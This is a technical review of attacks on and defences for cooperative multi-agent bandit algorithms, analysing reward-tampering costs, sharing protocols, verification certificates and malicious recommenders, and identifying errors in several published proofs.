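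Even with this weaker goal, the attacker can't always mislead every server. Suppose server 1 offers products A and B, and server 2 offers B and C. Misleading one server takes little tampering, since the attacker only has to suppress A on server 1 or B on server 2. To mislead both, it must get server 1 to show B often and server 2 to show C often. But each time server 1 shows B, it sends server 2 another clean record of a product that sells twice as well as C, so the attacker would have to keep erasing half of those sales indefinitely. By Proposition 2, the tampering required is again at least proportional to T.

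The proof assumes that the attacker misleads both agents over the same period, but misleading them in turn does not help it either. If the attacker suppresses B first, server 1 correctly shows A throughout, and A's record grows so long that falsifying it afterwards takes a large amount of corruption. If it suppresses A first, the same happens to B's record.

Zuo and colleagues turn the example into a test for any two agents. Write $\mathcal K_m$ for agent m's set of arms and $k^*_m$ for its best arm. Agents m and m′ conflict, meaning that an attacker cannot mislead both at sublinear cost, if

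$$\mathcal K_m\setminus\{k^*_m,k^*_{m'}\}=\varnothing\quad\text{or}\quad \mathcal K_{m'}\setminus\{k^*_m,k^*_{m'}\}=\varnothing.$$

Suppressing both best arms would leave one of the two agents with no other arm to choose. Since every agent has at least two arms, this happens only if that agent has exactly two, its own best arm and the other agent's.

An attacker may be unable to mislead a whole group of agents even when no two of them conflict. Suppose arms a, b, c and z are ordered from best to worst, and three agents have the arm sets {a,b,c}, {b,z} and {c,z}. No two of these agents conflict, but to mislead all three, the attacker would have to suppress a, b and c, which are all of the first agent's arms. That agent would keep picking suppressed arms and sending out clean rewards.

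To mislead a group, the attacker must choose a set S of arms to suppress such that every agent has at least one arm outside S. The attack then misleads every agent whose best arm is in S, so the number of victims is $\sum_{k\in S}M_k$, where $M_k$ is the number of agents whose best arm is k. The attacker must mislead all agents with the same best arm or none of them. It can't exclude an agent that has no arm outside S, because that agent would keep correcting the arm's average.

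### Choosing which arms to suppress

Affected Agents Selection (AAS) is Zuo and colleagues' method for choosing S. It sorts the arms by $M_k$, largest first, and goes down the list once. It adds an arm to S if every agent affected so far, including the new block, would still have an arm outside S, and skips the arm otherwise. It never removes an arm it has added.

Their Theorem 2 states that AAS always finds at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest group that can be misled together. A small counterexample disproves this. It has five arms, a, b, c, d and z, from best to worst, and the 37 agents in the table. The ten agents in the first row include at least one with each of the three pairs.

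| Agents' arms | Number of agents | Best arm | Misled if S = {a} | Misled if S = {b, c, d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b}, {a,c} or {a,d} | 10 | a | 10 | 0 |
| {b,z} | 9 | b | 0 | 9 |
| {c,z} | 9 | c | 0 | 9 |
| {d,z} | 9 | d | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 37 | | 10 | 27 |

AAS starts with a, because ten agents have it as their best arm and all ten have a fallback. It skips b because an agent with {a,b} would have no arm left to fall back on, and it skips c and d for the same reason. The arm z passes the test, but it is nobody's best arm, so adding it gains no agents. AAS ends with ten victims. An attacker who does not attack a can suppress b, c and d together, which makes 27 agents fall back on z. Ten is 37% of 27, and the theorem guarantees at least 18.

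AAS does worse with more arms. In a version with 20 arms, 19 agents each have arm a and one of 18 middle arms, and every such pair occurs at least once. Each middle arm is also the best arm of 18 other agents, whose only other arm is z. AAS misleads 19 agents, which is 6% of the 324 that could be misled.

The appendix proof relies on diminishing returns, the claim that adding a block to a larger collection never increases f by more than adding it to a smaller one, where f(X) is the largest number of conflict-free agents in a collection X of blocks. The example contradicts this claim when whole blocks are counted, as in AAS. Adding block c to block a leaves f at 10, but adding c to blocks a and b raises f from 10 to 18, because the best choice is then to drop a and keep b and c. The proof's justification is that a conflict with an agent in the smaller collection is also a conflict with an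 agent in the larger one. This is true, but it doesn't establish the claim, because the best selection from the larger collection may no longer include that agent.

Unless P = NP, no other fast method can restore the 63% guarantee in general, because the attacker's problem includes the maximum independent set problem, for which no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum. The arms other than z can be drawn as points, with a line between two points if some agent has just those two arms. The attacker then needs a set of points with no lines between them. If many extra agents each have z and one other arm, in equal numbers for each of the other arms, the largest group of victims comes from the largest such set.

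None of this makes a small group safer. With 20 arms there are about a million possible sets S, and an attacker can check them all by computer. The attack also still works despite the error in Theorem 2, because its later steps work for any S that leaves every agent a fallback arm.

### Choosing whose rewards to alter

An attacker can lower a suppressed arm's average only when an agent under attack picks that arm. Agents with different sets of arms return to it at different times, and if some pick it when no attacked agent does, they add uncorrupted rewards to the average.

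Target Agents Selection (TAS) deals with this by attacking the agent that will return to a suppressed arm first. For each arm k in S, it looks at the agents whose best arm is k, finds each one's fallback (its best arm outside S), and picks the agent whose fallback is worst. Suppose the attacker suppresses A, and one server falls back on B while another falls back on C, which is worse than B. A's optimistic estimate rises while nobody shows it and passes C's estimate before it reaches B's, so the server with C tries A first. The attacker alters that outcome, and A's estimate drops again before the server with B would return to A. The attacker needs at most one attacked agent for each arm in S, however many agents it misleads.

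TAS compares only agents whose best arm is k. Another agent may have both k and a better arm that the attacker has also suppressed, and its fallback may be worse than the chosen agent's. That agent then returns to k first, and the attacker doesn't corrupt its rewards unless TAS has picked it for a different arm. These uncorrupted rewards raise k's average until the chosen agent also returns and the attacker can push the average back down. The number of pulls should still grow like $\log T$, but with a larger constant than in the published bound. Comparing all the agents that have k would avoid the problem.

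### The attack with a known ranking

The Oracle Attack assumes that the attacker knows how the arms rank, though not their average rewards. It runs AAS and TAS, and whenever an attacked agent picks an arm k in S, it lowers that reward enough to ensure

$$\hat\mu(k)\le\min_{k'\notin S}\big\{\hat\mu(k')-2\beta(n(k'))-\Delta_0\big\},$$

with $\beta$ and the margin $\Delta_0$ as in the same-arms attack. The minimum places arm k below every arm that the attacker leaves alone, so k looks bad to any agent, whatever its fallback.

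Theorem 3 gives the result. Let $\Delta_{\min}$ be the smallest gap between neighbouring arms in the ranking and $d_k$ the amount by which arm k's average exceeds that of the worst arm. For T larger than a constant $T_0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the team's regret is at least

$$\Delta_{\min}\sum_{k\in S}\Big(M_kT-\frac{2a\log T}{\Delta_0^2}\Big),$$

and the attack cost is at most

$$\sum_{k\in S}\Big(\frac{a\log T}{2\Delta_0^2}(d_k+\Delta_0)+T_0\Big)$$

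plus a smaller term for sampling noise. The cost grows with the number of suppressed arms and with $\log T$. The number of misled agents doesn't appear in it. As in the same-arms setting, though, the size of a single change can grow with the group, here with the number of agents that have the same fallback.

The constant $T_0$, the time after which the attacked agents reliably return first, can be large. It must satisfy $T_0/\log T_0\ge c$, where $c$ includes $a/\Delta_0^2$ for each suppressed arm in an attacked agent's set. Zuo and colleagues' experiment uses $a=10$ and $\Delta_0=0.05$, so each such arm adds 4,000 to $c$. $T_0$ is then at least 43,000 rounds if the agent has one suppressed arm, 91,000 if it has two and 142,000 if it has three. The experiment lasts 100,000 rounds, so Theorem 3 does not cover it if any attacked agent has three suppressed arms among its five.

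Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only 7,900 rounds of regret out of 100,000 at these settings if an arm in S is the best arm of only one agent. As before, a larger margin helps the attacker. At $\Delta_0=0.5$, three suppressed arms contribute only about 800 rounds to $T_0$, and the rest depends on the gaps between the arms.

### Learning the ranking first

An attacker who does not know the ranking can make the agents find it out. In the first stage of Zuo and colleagues' Learning-Then-Attack method, the attacker inflates the rewards of arms with few observations until the group has sampled every arm

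$$L=\Big\lceil\frac{2\log(2K/\delta)}{\Delta_{\min}^2}\Big\rceil$$

times. The attacker sees the true rewards throughout, so it can rank the arms from them. Once an arm has L samples, the attacker undoes its earlier changes and restores the arm's true average. When every arm has enough samples, it runs the Oracle Attack.

With 20 arms, $\delta=0.1$ and a smallest gap of 0.1, L is 1,199. If each arm belongs to five of the attacked agents, this stage takes at most about 4,800 rounds. The attacker needs to know $\Delta_{\min}$ to decide when to stop, but not the ranking.

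This stage also leaves each arm with more than a thousand clean records. To suppress an arm afterwards, the attacker has to outweigh all of those records the first time an attacked agent picks it. For an arm whose mean reward is 2.5 above the worst arm's, that means subtracting about 3,000 from a single reward, which is possible only where rewards are unbounded.

Theorem 4 gives the same regret as Theorem 3 and adds a learning cost of

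$$\frac{4K\log T}{c\,\Delta_{\min}^2}\big(d_1+\beta(1)+b\big),$$

where $d_1$ is the gap between the best and worst arms, b an upper limit on the average rewards, and c a number such that at least $cM$ of the agents attacked in this stage have any given arm. The proof actually yields $\log(2K/\delta)$ in place of $\log T$, so the learning cost does not grow with T at all. It is still large. With the numbers above, average rewards between 0 and 5, and $c=1/4$, the smaller version of the bound comes to about 2.3 million, or more than 1 for each of the group's 2 million pulls.

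The dependence on c also weakens the claim that attacking a few agents is enough. If c stays fixed as the group grows, the attacker must alter the rewards of at least $cM$ agents during the learning stage, a constant share of the group. If it attacks only a handful, c shrinks like $1/M$ and the bound on the learning cost grows in proportion to M. So only the attacker who already knows the ranking can attack few agents and still have a bound on total cost that does not grow with M.

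### The different-arms experiments

Zuo and colleagues tested both attacks over 100,000 rounds on 20 simulated agents, each with five of 20 arms. They used the same reward distributions as in their same-arms experiments. They ran each attack with and without AAS, added a run with no attack, and repeated everything ten times.

Both attacks caused the most regret when they used AAS. Without it, average regret per round settled at a lower constant, so some agents still had linear regret, but the attack reached fewer of them. The attack cost per round fell towards zero in all cases, though it was higher at the start for Learning-Then-Attack because of its learning stage.

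These results support the idea that an attacker should choose its victims as a group. With five arms each, no two agents in the experiment can conflict under the pairwise test, so any benefit from AAS must come from the check on the whole group. The results give little evidence of how close AAS gets to the best choice, because Zuo and colleagues measured average regret, not the number of agents misled, and did not compare AAS with an exhaustive search, which is feasible for 20 arms.

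Giving each agent five random arms offers little protection. Suppose the attacker suppresses the top 12 of the 20 arms. An agent's best arm is among those 12 more than 99% of the time, but all five of its arms are among them only 5% of the time. In a group of 20, about one agent on average therefore has no unsuppressed arm to fall back on, and the attacker can usually avoid this by not suppressing one of that agent's arms.

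### Which agents protect the others

Diverse arm sets protect a group when some agent will keep picking a good arm however the attacker changes the arm's estimated reward. An agent with only one arm would give the surest protection. Zuo and colleagues exclude such agents as trivial, but an agent that can only pick arm k sends uncorrupted rewards from k in every round, so the attacker needs a lot of corruption to turn any recipient against k. An agent with several arms gives the same protection only if the attacker would have to suppress all of them.

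Agents normally supply each other with clean evidence, but much of this stops under attack. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploration for Free* that an agent can pick its own best arm without regret and share the results with agents for whom that arm is inferior. In their example, three arms rank from 1 (best) to 3, and three agents have the arm sets {1,2,3}, {2,3} and {3}. Each arm is some agent's best arm, and their algorithm's regret stays bounded by a constant however long it runs. Suppose the same agents run CO-UCB and an attacker suppresses arms 1 and 2. The first two agents are misled into falling back on arm 3, so they stop supplying regret-free evidence about arms 1 and 2. The third agent still sends clean rewards, but only from arm 3, and these don't help the other two.

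A similar limit applies to a single learner with related arms. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) considers arms whose rewards all depend on the same unknown weights, so clean rewards from the target arm also give information about the others. The attacker can make another arm look worse only through combinations of features that have no effect on the target's reward. In some environments this isn't enough, and no attack can succeed with only a small total change to the rewards.

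This protection depends on which agents have which arms, so it is not a substitute for a learner built to resist tampering, such as the one for agents with different arms in *Multi-agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It also depends on agents continuing to broadcast after they have settled on an arm. In CO-AAE, a second algorithm from Yang, Chen and colleagues, an agent permanently drops an arm once that arm's confidence interval lies entirely below another arm's. An agent with one arm left stops sending rewards, so the total number of messages grows only like $\log T$.

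In the shop where server 2 has only A and B, server 2 would settle on one of them under CO-AAE and stop broadcasting. Server 1 would receive on the order of $\log T$ clean records, which an attacker could outweigh with corruption of the same order. The linear corruption required in Proposition 1 therefore depends on CO-UCB broadcasting every reward, and a group that switches to CO-AAE to save messages would probably lose that protection.

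## Whether sharing raw rewards, totals or recommendations changes the damage

Agents that share every raw reward also share the altered ones, but this need not cause more regret than sharing running totals, because an agent that receives every raw reward can add them up and get the same totals. In January 2026, Shi claimed that the same tampering can cause up to M times more team regret when agents share raw rewards than when they share totals or arm recommendations, which is therefore wrong for totals. Recommendations do change what an attacker can achieve, but not in the way Shi's bounds describe.

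### The three protocols and effective corruption

In Shi's model, all agents have the same arms, and each reward is a list of D scores, one per objective. The shop might record whether a visitor bought the product, for example, and how they rated it. A fixed function turns an arm's average scores into one number, and the best arm has the highest number. Raising a score never lowers this number, which changes by at most L times the largest change in any score. With a single objective and no transformation, this is the ordinary bandit problem, and L = 1. The adversary can alter any reward, but its changes can total at most C across the whole team.

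To compare the three protocols (sharing raw rewards, running totals or only arm recommendations), Shi counts copies. The multiplicity $\rho_{m,t}$ is the number of averages in the group that include the reward agent m received in round t. It equals M under raw sharing, because every receiver adds the reward to its own data. It equals 1 under the other two protocols, because totals go into one shared record and recommendations carry no rewards. The effective corruption weights each change $c_{m,t}$ by its multiplicity:

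$$C_{\text{eff}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\rho_{m,t}\,|c_{m,t}|.$$

It equals MC under raw sharing and C otherwise. Shi's Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, team regret is at most a constant times

$$L\Big(\sqrt{KMT\log(2DKMT/\delta)}+C_{\text{eff}}\log(1+MT)\Big).$$

Theorem 2 adds a lower bound of order $\sqrt{KMT}+MC$ under raw sharing, which would make the factor of M unavoidable.

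The claimed difference is large. With 20 agents, 20 arms, five objectives, 10,000 rounds, L = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, a bound guarantees nothing once it exceeds the team's 200,000 pulls. Using the constants in Shi's proof, the bound for raw rewards passes that level when C is about 360, while the bound for totals stays below it until C reaches about 7,100.

### Copying an average does not change it

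Suppose 20 servers have each shown product A to 100 visitors and sold 30, and an attacker erases 20 of server 1's sales. If the servers share totals, A's record is 580 sales from 2,000 showings, or 29%. If they share raw rewards, each server has its own list of the same 2,000 showings, with the same 20 sales missing, and also computes 29%. The 20 lists contain 400 false entries out of 40,000, which is the same 1% as in each list.

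The number of copies of the false entries does not by itself determine the damage, because the true entries are copied too and each copy of the average guides only one agent. Twenty identical averages that each guide one server do the same damage as one average that guides all 20. With either kind of message, agents choose the same arms in every round, apart from ties, if they exchange messages at the same times and use the same selection rule.

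The factor of M enters Theorem 1 through the confidence margin. Shi's learner allows in advance for the tampering it may face, with a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2DKMT/\delta)}{2n_k}}+\frac{C_{\text{eff},k}}{n_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of observations of arm k in the average, and $C_{\text{eff},k}$ is the part of the effective corruption that falls on that arm. Under raw sharing, $n_k$ counts the whole group's observations. If the adversary changes arm k's rewards by $C_k$ in total, it can shift their average by at most $C_k/n_k$. Shi's margin allows for $MC_k/n_k$, which is M times more than can happen. With the smaller margin, the same argument gives raw sharing the same corruption term as totals.

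An oversized margin increases regret even if nobody tampers. The group keeps returning to an inferior arm until the margin falls below the arm's gap $\Delta_k$, which takes about $MC_k/\Delta_k$ pulls and adds about $MC_k$ to the regret. The factor of $M$ appears because the margin allows for $M$ times the possible tampering.

Under recommendation-only sharing, Shi's proof makes the opposite mistake. Each agent's average contains only its own observations, but the proof adds up the margins as if the team had a single count for each arm. With separate counts, the first term of the bound becomes $M\sqrt{KT}$, which is $\sqrt M$ times larger, or about 4.5 times for 20 agents. To make up that difference, recommendations have to reduce how much agents explore. If any one agent could be the only victim, every agent must allow for the whole budget C, and the corruption term also grows to order MC.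 So for learners that prepare for a known C, the extra factor of M applies to sharing recommendations, not to sharing raw rewards. A learner that reacts only to the tampering it encounters could avoid this extra factor.

Shi's margins also require knowing how the tampering is divided among the arms. A learner that knows only the total amount of tampering, C, has to allow for all of it on every arm, which raises the corruption term for shared totals from C to KC. This matches the single-learner result of Wang, Zuo and colleagues for an adversary that moves late.

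### The lower-bound proof exceeds its budget

A group that shares raw rewards can run any algorithm designed for totals. If regret of order MC were unavoidable with raw rewards, it would be unavoidable with totals too, and Shi's own upper bound for totals would be false.

Theorem 2 contains an accounting error. Its proof considers two arms that give rewards of 0 or 1. One gives 1 half the time, and the other does so with a slightly higher probability, $\tfrac12+g$. The adversary changes just enough of the better arm's 1s to 0s that both arms appear to give 1 half the time. This takes an average of $g$ corruption per pull of the better arm. The group can't tell which arm is better, so its regret is of order $gMT$. Shi sets $g=C/(8T)$, which makes the regret of order $MC$.

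But if the group picks the better arm in all MT pulls, the expected tampering is

$$g\,MT=\frac{MC}{8},$$

which exceeds the budget C as soon as M exceeds 8. The proof asserts a limit of C/8, which doesn't follow from this choice of $g$. With 20 agents, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 1,000, the gap is 0.0125 and the expected tampering can reach 2,500. Even if the group picks the better arm only half the time, the adversary needs 1,250.

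Setting $g=C/(8MT)$ keeps the expected tampering within C/8, and the argument then gives regret of order C. Liu, Li and Li (2021) had already proved this weaker result in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, which shows that any group algorithm with near-optimal regret without tampering must have an additive term of order C in its expected team regret.

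### The simulation

Shi also reports a gap in simulations with 20 arms and five objectives, each scored 0 or 1, over 10,000 rounds. The simulations use groups of 5, 10 and 20 agents, with results averaged over 50 random instances. Shi tried three ways to combine the objectives: a weighted sum, the lowest of the five averages, and a smooth function that gives most weight to the highest averages.

When agents shared raw rewards, team regret rose with C at a rate roughly proportional to the number of agents. When they shared totals, the rate stayed about the same as the group grew. When they shared only recommendations, regret rose with C at the same rate as with totals, but it was higher when C was small because agents had to coordinate with less information. In exchange, the team sent only on the order of $M\log T$ arm names.

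The difference between raw rewards and totals most likely comes from the margin in Theorem 1, which is M times wider under raw sharing and would produce exactly this pattern. It cannot come from the information in the messages, since two learners with the same averages and the same rule would produce the same curve. Giving both learners the same margin would test whether the margin causes the difference. Another test would be to configure the raw-sharing learner to withstand C but leave its rewards uncorrupted. If its regret still rose in proportion to MC, the margin would be responsible.

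Wang and Xu (2026) nevertheless repeated the claim in May, in the review of related research in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*. Their algorithms and experiments include no adversary, so the paper adds no evidence for it.

### Where a factor of M can arise

Other bounds for groups under tampering also contain a factor of M in some cases, depending on which agents collect the evidence about each arm. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues divides the K arms among the M agents, so each agent explores about K/M of them. Agents send their estimates to a leader but never share raw rewards. The corruption term in the team's regret is still of order MC, because one agent supplies most of the evidence about an arm. Tampering with that agent's rewards shifts the estimate as much as it would for a lone learner, and all M agents then act on that estimate.

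Ghaffari and colleagues let agents share their corrupted rewards with each other, and the team's extra regret is of order

$$\frac{M}{M_{\min}}\,C,$$

where $M_{\min}$ is the number of agents that have the least widely available arm. If every agent has every arm, this is C, although the agents exchange rewards. If only one agent has some arm, it is MC, for much the same reason as in Liu and colleagues' algorithm.

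Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, obtain a corruption term of C/M per agent, or C for the team, when agents pool their totals at the end of each phase. Agents that receive raw rewards could compute those totals themselves and so get the same guarantee. The team term is smaller by a factor of M than the MC that Liu and colleagues obtain for the team. In their comparison of algorithms, Hu and Chen list that team bound beside their own per-agent bound of C/M, which makes the improvement look like a factor of M².

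Liu et al. and Hu and Chen both assume an adversary that must act before it sees which arms the agents choose. Their bounds therefore do not directly apply to Shi's adversary, which acts after seeing the choices. The equivalence of raw rewards and totals does not depend on when the adversary acts.

### Sharing compared with not sharing

Pooling lets one altered reward reach every agent, but it dilutes the effect. In the shop example, the 20 sales erased at server 1 lower all 20 servers' estimates of A from 30% to 29%, and every server still chooses A over product B, which sells to 20% of visitors. If the servers had kept their records to themselves, server 1's estimate of A would have fallen to 10% and it would have switched to B, while the other 19 would have been unaffected.

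For a fixed set of records, pooling does not reduce the tampering needed to mislead every server. To push A below B on all 20 servers, the attacker has to erase more than 200 of the 600 sales whether or not the servers pool. Pooling helps the attacker because the group collects fewer records before it rejects an arm. The attacker has to falsify the evidence 20 times to make isolated servers each reject A, but only once for a pooling group, which is why the total tampering needed against CO-UCB hardly depends on M. Tampering that would mislead one isolated server can mislead all 20 when they pool, provided the attacker can make large enough changes or reach enough servers. This M-fold difference is between groups that pool and groups that don't, and it is the same whether they share raw rewards or totals.

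When agents share only recommendations, altered rewards stay with the agent that received them, but they can still lead that agent to make a bad recommendation. The harm then depends on what the receivers do with it. If each receiver tests a recommended arm against its own alternatives, a bad recommendation wastes a few trials. Receivers are more exposed in schemes like those of Vial and colleagues, where each agent explores only its assigned arms and relies on others to recommend the rest. An attacker who makes the best arm look poor to the agents assigned to it can keep it from ever being recommended to the others. If only one agent has that assignment, misleading the whole group takes about as much tampering as misleading a single learner.

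### Verified rewards and certificates

If C is of order MT, the adversary can change rewards by a constant amount on average and hide a gap of that size throughout learning. No protocol can then guarantee sublinear regret from the observed rewards alone. For example, a budget of 20,000 is enough to hide a gap of 0.1 over 200,000 pulls.

Verification gives the learner a limited number of rewards that the adversary cannot have altered. A shop might confirm a sale with the payment processor, which is too slow or expensive to do every time. Rangi and colleagues showed in 2021 that with on the order of $\log T$ verifications, a single learner can keep its regret at order $\log T$ however much the attacker tampers. Their algorithm, Secure-UCB, uses the observed average of each arm but calculates the confidence margin from the number of verified rewards, so unverified data cannot shrink the margin.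 It also tracks the average of the verified rewards to decide when to check again.

Shi adapts verification to groups. An agent decides whether to verify before it sees the reward, so the verified rewards remain a fair sample. It then broadcasts the arm and the verified reward, and all agents maintain a common average of the verified rewards only. For an arm with n of them, the certificate is an interval around the number computed from that average, with half-width

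$$\varepsilon=L\sqrt{\frac{\log(2DKMT/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Agents otherwise follow an ordinary recommendation-only protocol. Once the lower end of one arm's interval is at least as high as the upper ends of all the others, every agent switches to that arm permanently. Tampering cannot make the group commit to the wrong arm unless some interval misses the true value, which happens with probability $\delta$.

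The proof guarantees that this happens once $\varepsilon$ is at most a quarter of the smallest gap, $\Delta$. Each verified estimate may be wrong by $\varepsilon$, and each interval extends another $\varepsilon$ beyond it, so two arms can need a gap of $4\varepsilon$ to separate. Solving for n gives the number of verified pulls for each arm:

$$n\ge\frac{8L^2}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{2DKMT}{\delta}.$$

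With the settings of Shi's largest simulated group, L = 1 and an error probability of 5%, the logarithm is about 20.5. The table shows how many verifications the guarantee then requires.

| Smallest gap | Verified pulls per arm | Total for 20 arms | Share of the 200,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16,400 | 328,000 | 164% |
| 0.2 | 4,100 | 82,000 | 41% |
| 0.3 | 1,820 | 36,400 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 656 | 13,100 | 7% |

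At a gap of 0.1, the group could verify every reward it receives and still not obtain the guarantee, which is attainable only for gaps above about 0.13. The requirement is pessimistic because verified averages are usually much closer to the truth than the intervals allow, so certification will often come when $\varepsilon$ is about half the gap. At a gap of 0.1, that takes about 82,000 verifications, which is a quarter of the number needed for the guarantee but still two fifths of all pulls.

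In Shi's simulation with C of order MT, groups that exchanged plain recommendations had high regret even with a moderate number of verifications. Groups that shared certificates improved sharply once the number of verifications crossed the threshold. Given the figures above, the simulated instances either had fairly wide gaps or reached certification well before the point where it is guaranteed.

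Theorem 3 also states that the team's regret with enough verification doesn't depend on C. The proof is incomplete, because it bounds the regret from unverified pulls before certification by the protocol's regret without tampering. An adversary with a large budget can mislead the agents throughout that period. The team can avoid this by verifying every pull from the start and trying the arms in turn. Its regret before certification is then at most the number of verified pulls times the largest gap, whatever the value of C.

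This still causes a lot of regret. If all 19 inferior arms have a gap of 0.2, verifying 82,000 pulls, taking the arms in turn, adds about 15,600 in regret, compared with 38,000 for choosing at random throughout. Most of this regret comes from treating all arms alike. The group could stop verifying an arm once another arm's interval lies above its own, so clearly bad arms would need far fewer checks.

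With Shi's certificates, agents share raw rewards, but only those known to be clean. This also depends on the agents being honest, because a malicious agent could label an invented reward as verified. Shi's adversary alters rewards but controls no members of the group. To guard against malicious agents, receivers would need their own way to check the label, such as a signature from the payment processor.

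## False recommendations and how far they spread across a network

A malicious agent that can only recommend arms cannot falsify anyone's data, so its attack cost, measured as changes to rewards, is zero. It instead wastes the receiver's trials.

Agents that exchange recommendations save effort by leaving most arms untried. An agent can lose that saving by trying too many bad recommendations or by ignoring an honest neighbour's good ones.

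### How gossip divides the exploration

In a gossip scheme with K arms and M agents, each agent explores a permanent share of about K/M arms and asks random neighbours to recommend others. In the version from *The Gossiping Insert-Eliminate Algorithm for Multi-Agent Bandits* (Chawla, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2020), each agent also has two slots for arms that can change. If the agents are a shop's 20 servers and the arms are its 100 products, each server has five permanent products and two that can change.

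Each server works in phases that get longer. During a phase, it runs UCB on its seven products. At the end, it queries a random neighbour for the product that neighbour showed most often during the phase, and the neighbour replies with the product's seven-bit number. If the server already has that product, nothing changes. Otherwise, the new product replaces whichever of the two changing products the server showed less often in the phase.

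In a long phase, UCB shows the best of a server's current products far more often than the others, so the most-shown product is a good recommendation. Through these recommendations, the best product overall, A, eventually spreads to every server. A server may drop A after a run of bad luck, but it gets A back the next time a neighbour recommends it.

Chawla and colleagues proved that each agent's regret is at most

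$$4\gamma\ln T\sum_{j=2}^{\lceil K/M\rceil+2}\frac{1}{\Delta_j}$$

plus a term that does not grow with T. Here $\Delta_j$ is the gap of the j-th best arm and $\gamma>3$ sets the width of the UCB margin. If all the gaps equal $\Delta$, the sum has K/M + 1 terms. That is six inferior arms per server in the example, compared with 99 for a server on its own. They also proved that an agent's regret must be at least of order $(K/M)\log T/\Delta$ even if every agent sees every reward in the group. Gossip is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible, provided there are no more agents than arms. Beyond that point the upper bound hardly improves, because every agent still has at least one permanent arm and two changing ones.

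When all agents are honest, the shape of the network affects only the part of the regret bound that doesn't grow with T, which includes the time the best arm takes to spread. Recommendations spread slowly on a ring, where each agent has two neighbours. For 25 agents whose j-th phase ends at round $j^3$, the part of the bound that depends on the network is about 280 times larger on a ring than on a complete graph, where all agents are linked to each other. In simulations with 25 agents and 75 arms, Chawla and colleagues found higher regret on the ring than on the complete graph, but agents on either network did better than agents working alone.

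### One malicious recommender is enough

Gossip spares a server from having to try 93 products. A malicious server can undo this gain by recommending those products one after another.

*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, an earlier paper by Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020, revised 2021), shows that a single malicious agent recommending random arms is enough to bring the honest agents' regret back to order $K\log T/\Delta$, the rate for working alone. Honest agents choose whom to ask at random, so they keep asking the malicious agent. The number of requests grows like a power of $T$ and there are only $K$ arms, so the malicious agent eventually recommends every arm to every honest agent. Each honest agent then needs on the order of $\log T/\Delta^2$ trials to reject each inferior arm.

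A malicious server needs many rounds to recommend most of the products to an honest server. Suppose 20 honest servers and one malicious server are all linked, phase j ends at round $j^2$, and each honest server makes one request per phase. In a million rounds, an honest server makes 1,000 requests, of which about 50 go to the malicious server. If the malicious server recommends products at random, those 50 recommendations cover about 40 of the 100 products. After ten million rounds, its recommendations cover about 80. A short-lived group would therefore keep much of the benefit of gossip, even with a malicious server in it.

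In the long run, the malicious server can't raise the other servers' regret much above what it would be if they worked alone. Once an honest server has A and has tested it properly, it shows A more than any other product, so a bad recommendation replaces the other changing product instead of A.

### Blocking the sender of a bad recommendation

The defence in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* uses the fact that the receiver tests every recommendation anyway. It works as follows:

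1. At the end of phase j − 1, an agent receives a recommendation and adds the arm to its set.
2. It runs UCB during phase j.
3. If the recommended arm is not the one it pulled most in phase j, it blocks the sender until phase $j^\eta$, where $\eta>1$ is a fixed exponent.
4. When the block ends, the sender becomes one of the neighbours the agent may ask again.

With $\eta=2$, an agent that receives a bad recommendation in phase 10 blocks the sender until phase 100. If the sender's next recommendation, in phase 100, is also bad, the block lasts until phase 10,000. A first offence in phase 100 would lead to the same block, because the length depends on when the offence happens and not on the sender's record. A malicious agent therefore gains little by behaving well for a long time first.

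Blocks have to end because honest agents also make bad recommendations early on, before they have enough data or have heard about the best arm. A permanent block could cut off an honest agent for an early mistake.

To see what a malicious agent can still waste, note that a block that starts at round t ends at about round $t^\eta$. The last few times at which it can get a hearing before round T are therefore about $T$, $T^{1/\eta}$, $T^{1/\eta^2}$ and so on. It can name a different bad arm each time, and the receiver spends a number of trials proportional to the logarithm of the time on each. These add up to

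$$\log T\Big(1+\frac1\eta+\frac1{\eta^2}+\cdots\Big)=\frac{\eta}{\eta-1}\log T,$$

or $2\log T$ when $\eta=2$. However many arms there are, one malicious agent costs each honest agent about as much as a couple of extra inferior arms.

The bound on an honest agent's long-run regret is accordingly of order

$$\Big(B+\frac KH\Big)\frac{\log T}{\Delta}.$$

With 100 arms, 20 honest agents and three malicious ones, the factor in front is 3 + 5 = 8, compared with 100 for an agent alone. The constants in the theorem make the saving smaller. When all the gaps are equal, it counts

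$$\frac{2\eta-1}{\eta-1}(B+2)+\frac KH+1$$

inferior arms, which comes to 21 for $\eta=2$, against 99. So the guaranteed saving is nearly fivefold, not twelvefold. A larger $\eta$ lowers the cost of each malicious agent, though never below 2 in this formula, but it also makes mistaken blocks of honest agents last longer.

Each additional malicious agent adds 3 to the count. The bound stays below 99 until there are 29 malicious agents, more than the 20 honest ones. Blocking doesn't need an honest majority, because an honest agent judges each recommendation by its own rewards. Methods that filter neighbours' reward reports need stronger assumptions. Hu and colleagues require an honest majority among neighbours. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), each agent must know an upper limit on the number of its malicious neighbours.

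### Who has the best arm, and for whom it is best

The figure of 8 is based on the assumption that at least one honest agent has the best arm among its permanent arms. That assumption fails if the servers split the products with no overlap and the server with A is malicious. No honest server is then guaranteed to test A.

Overlapping shares address this problem. If each of 20 honest servers draws 15 of the 100 products at random, at least one of them gets A with a probability of about 95%. But each server then has 15 permanent products instead of five, which raises the factor for three malicious servers from 8 to 18, or from 21 to 31 with the theorem's constants. Blocking still helps, but protecting against the loss of an arm adds more to the factor here than the three malicious servers do.

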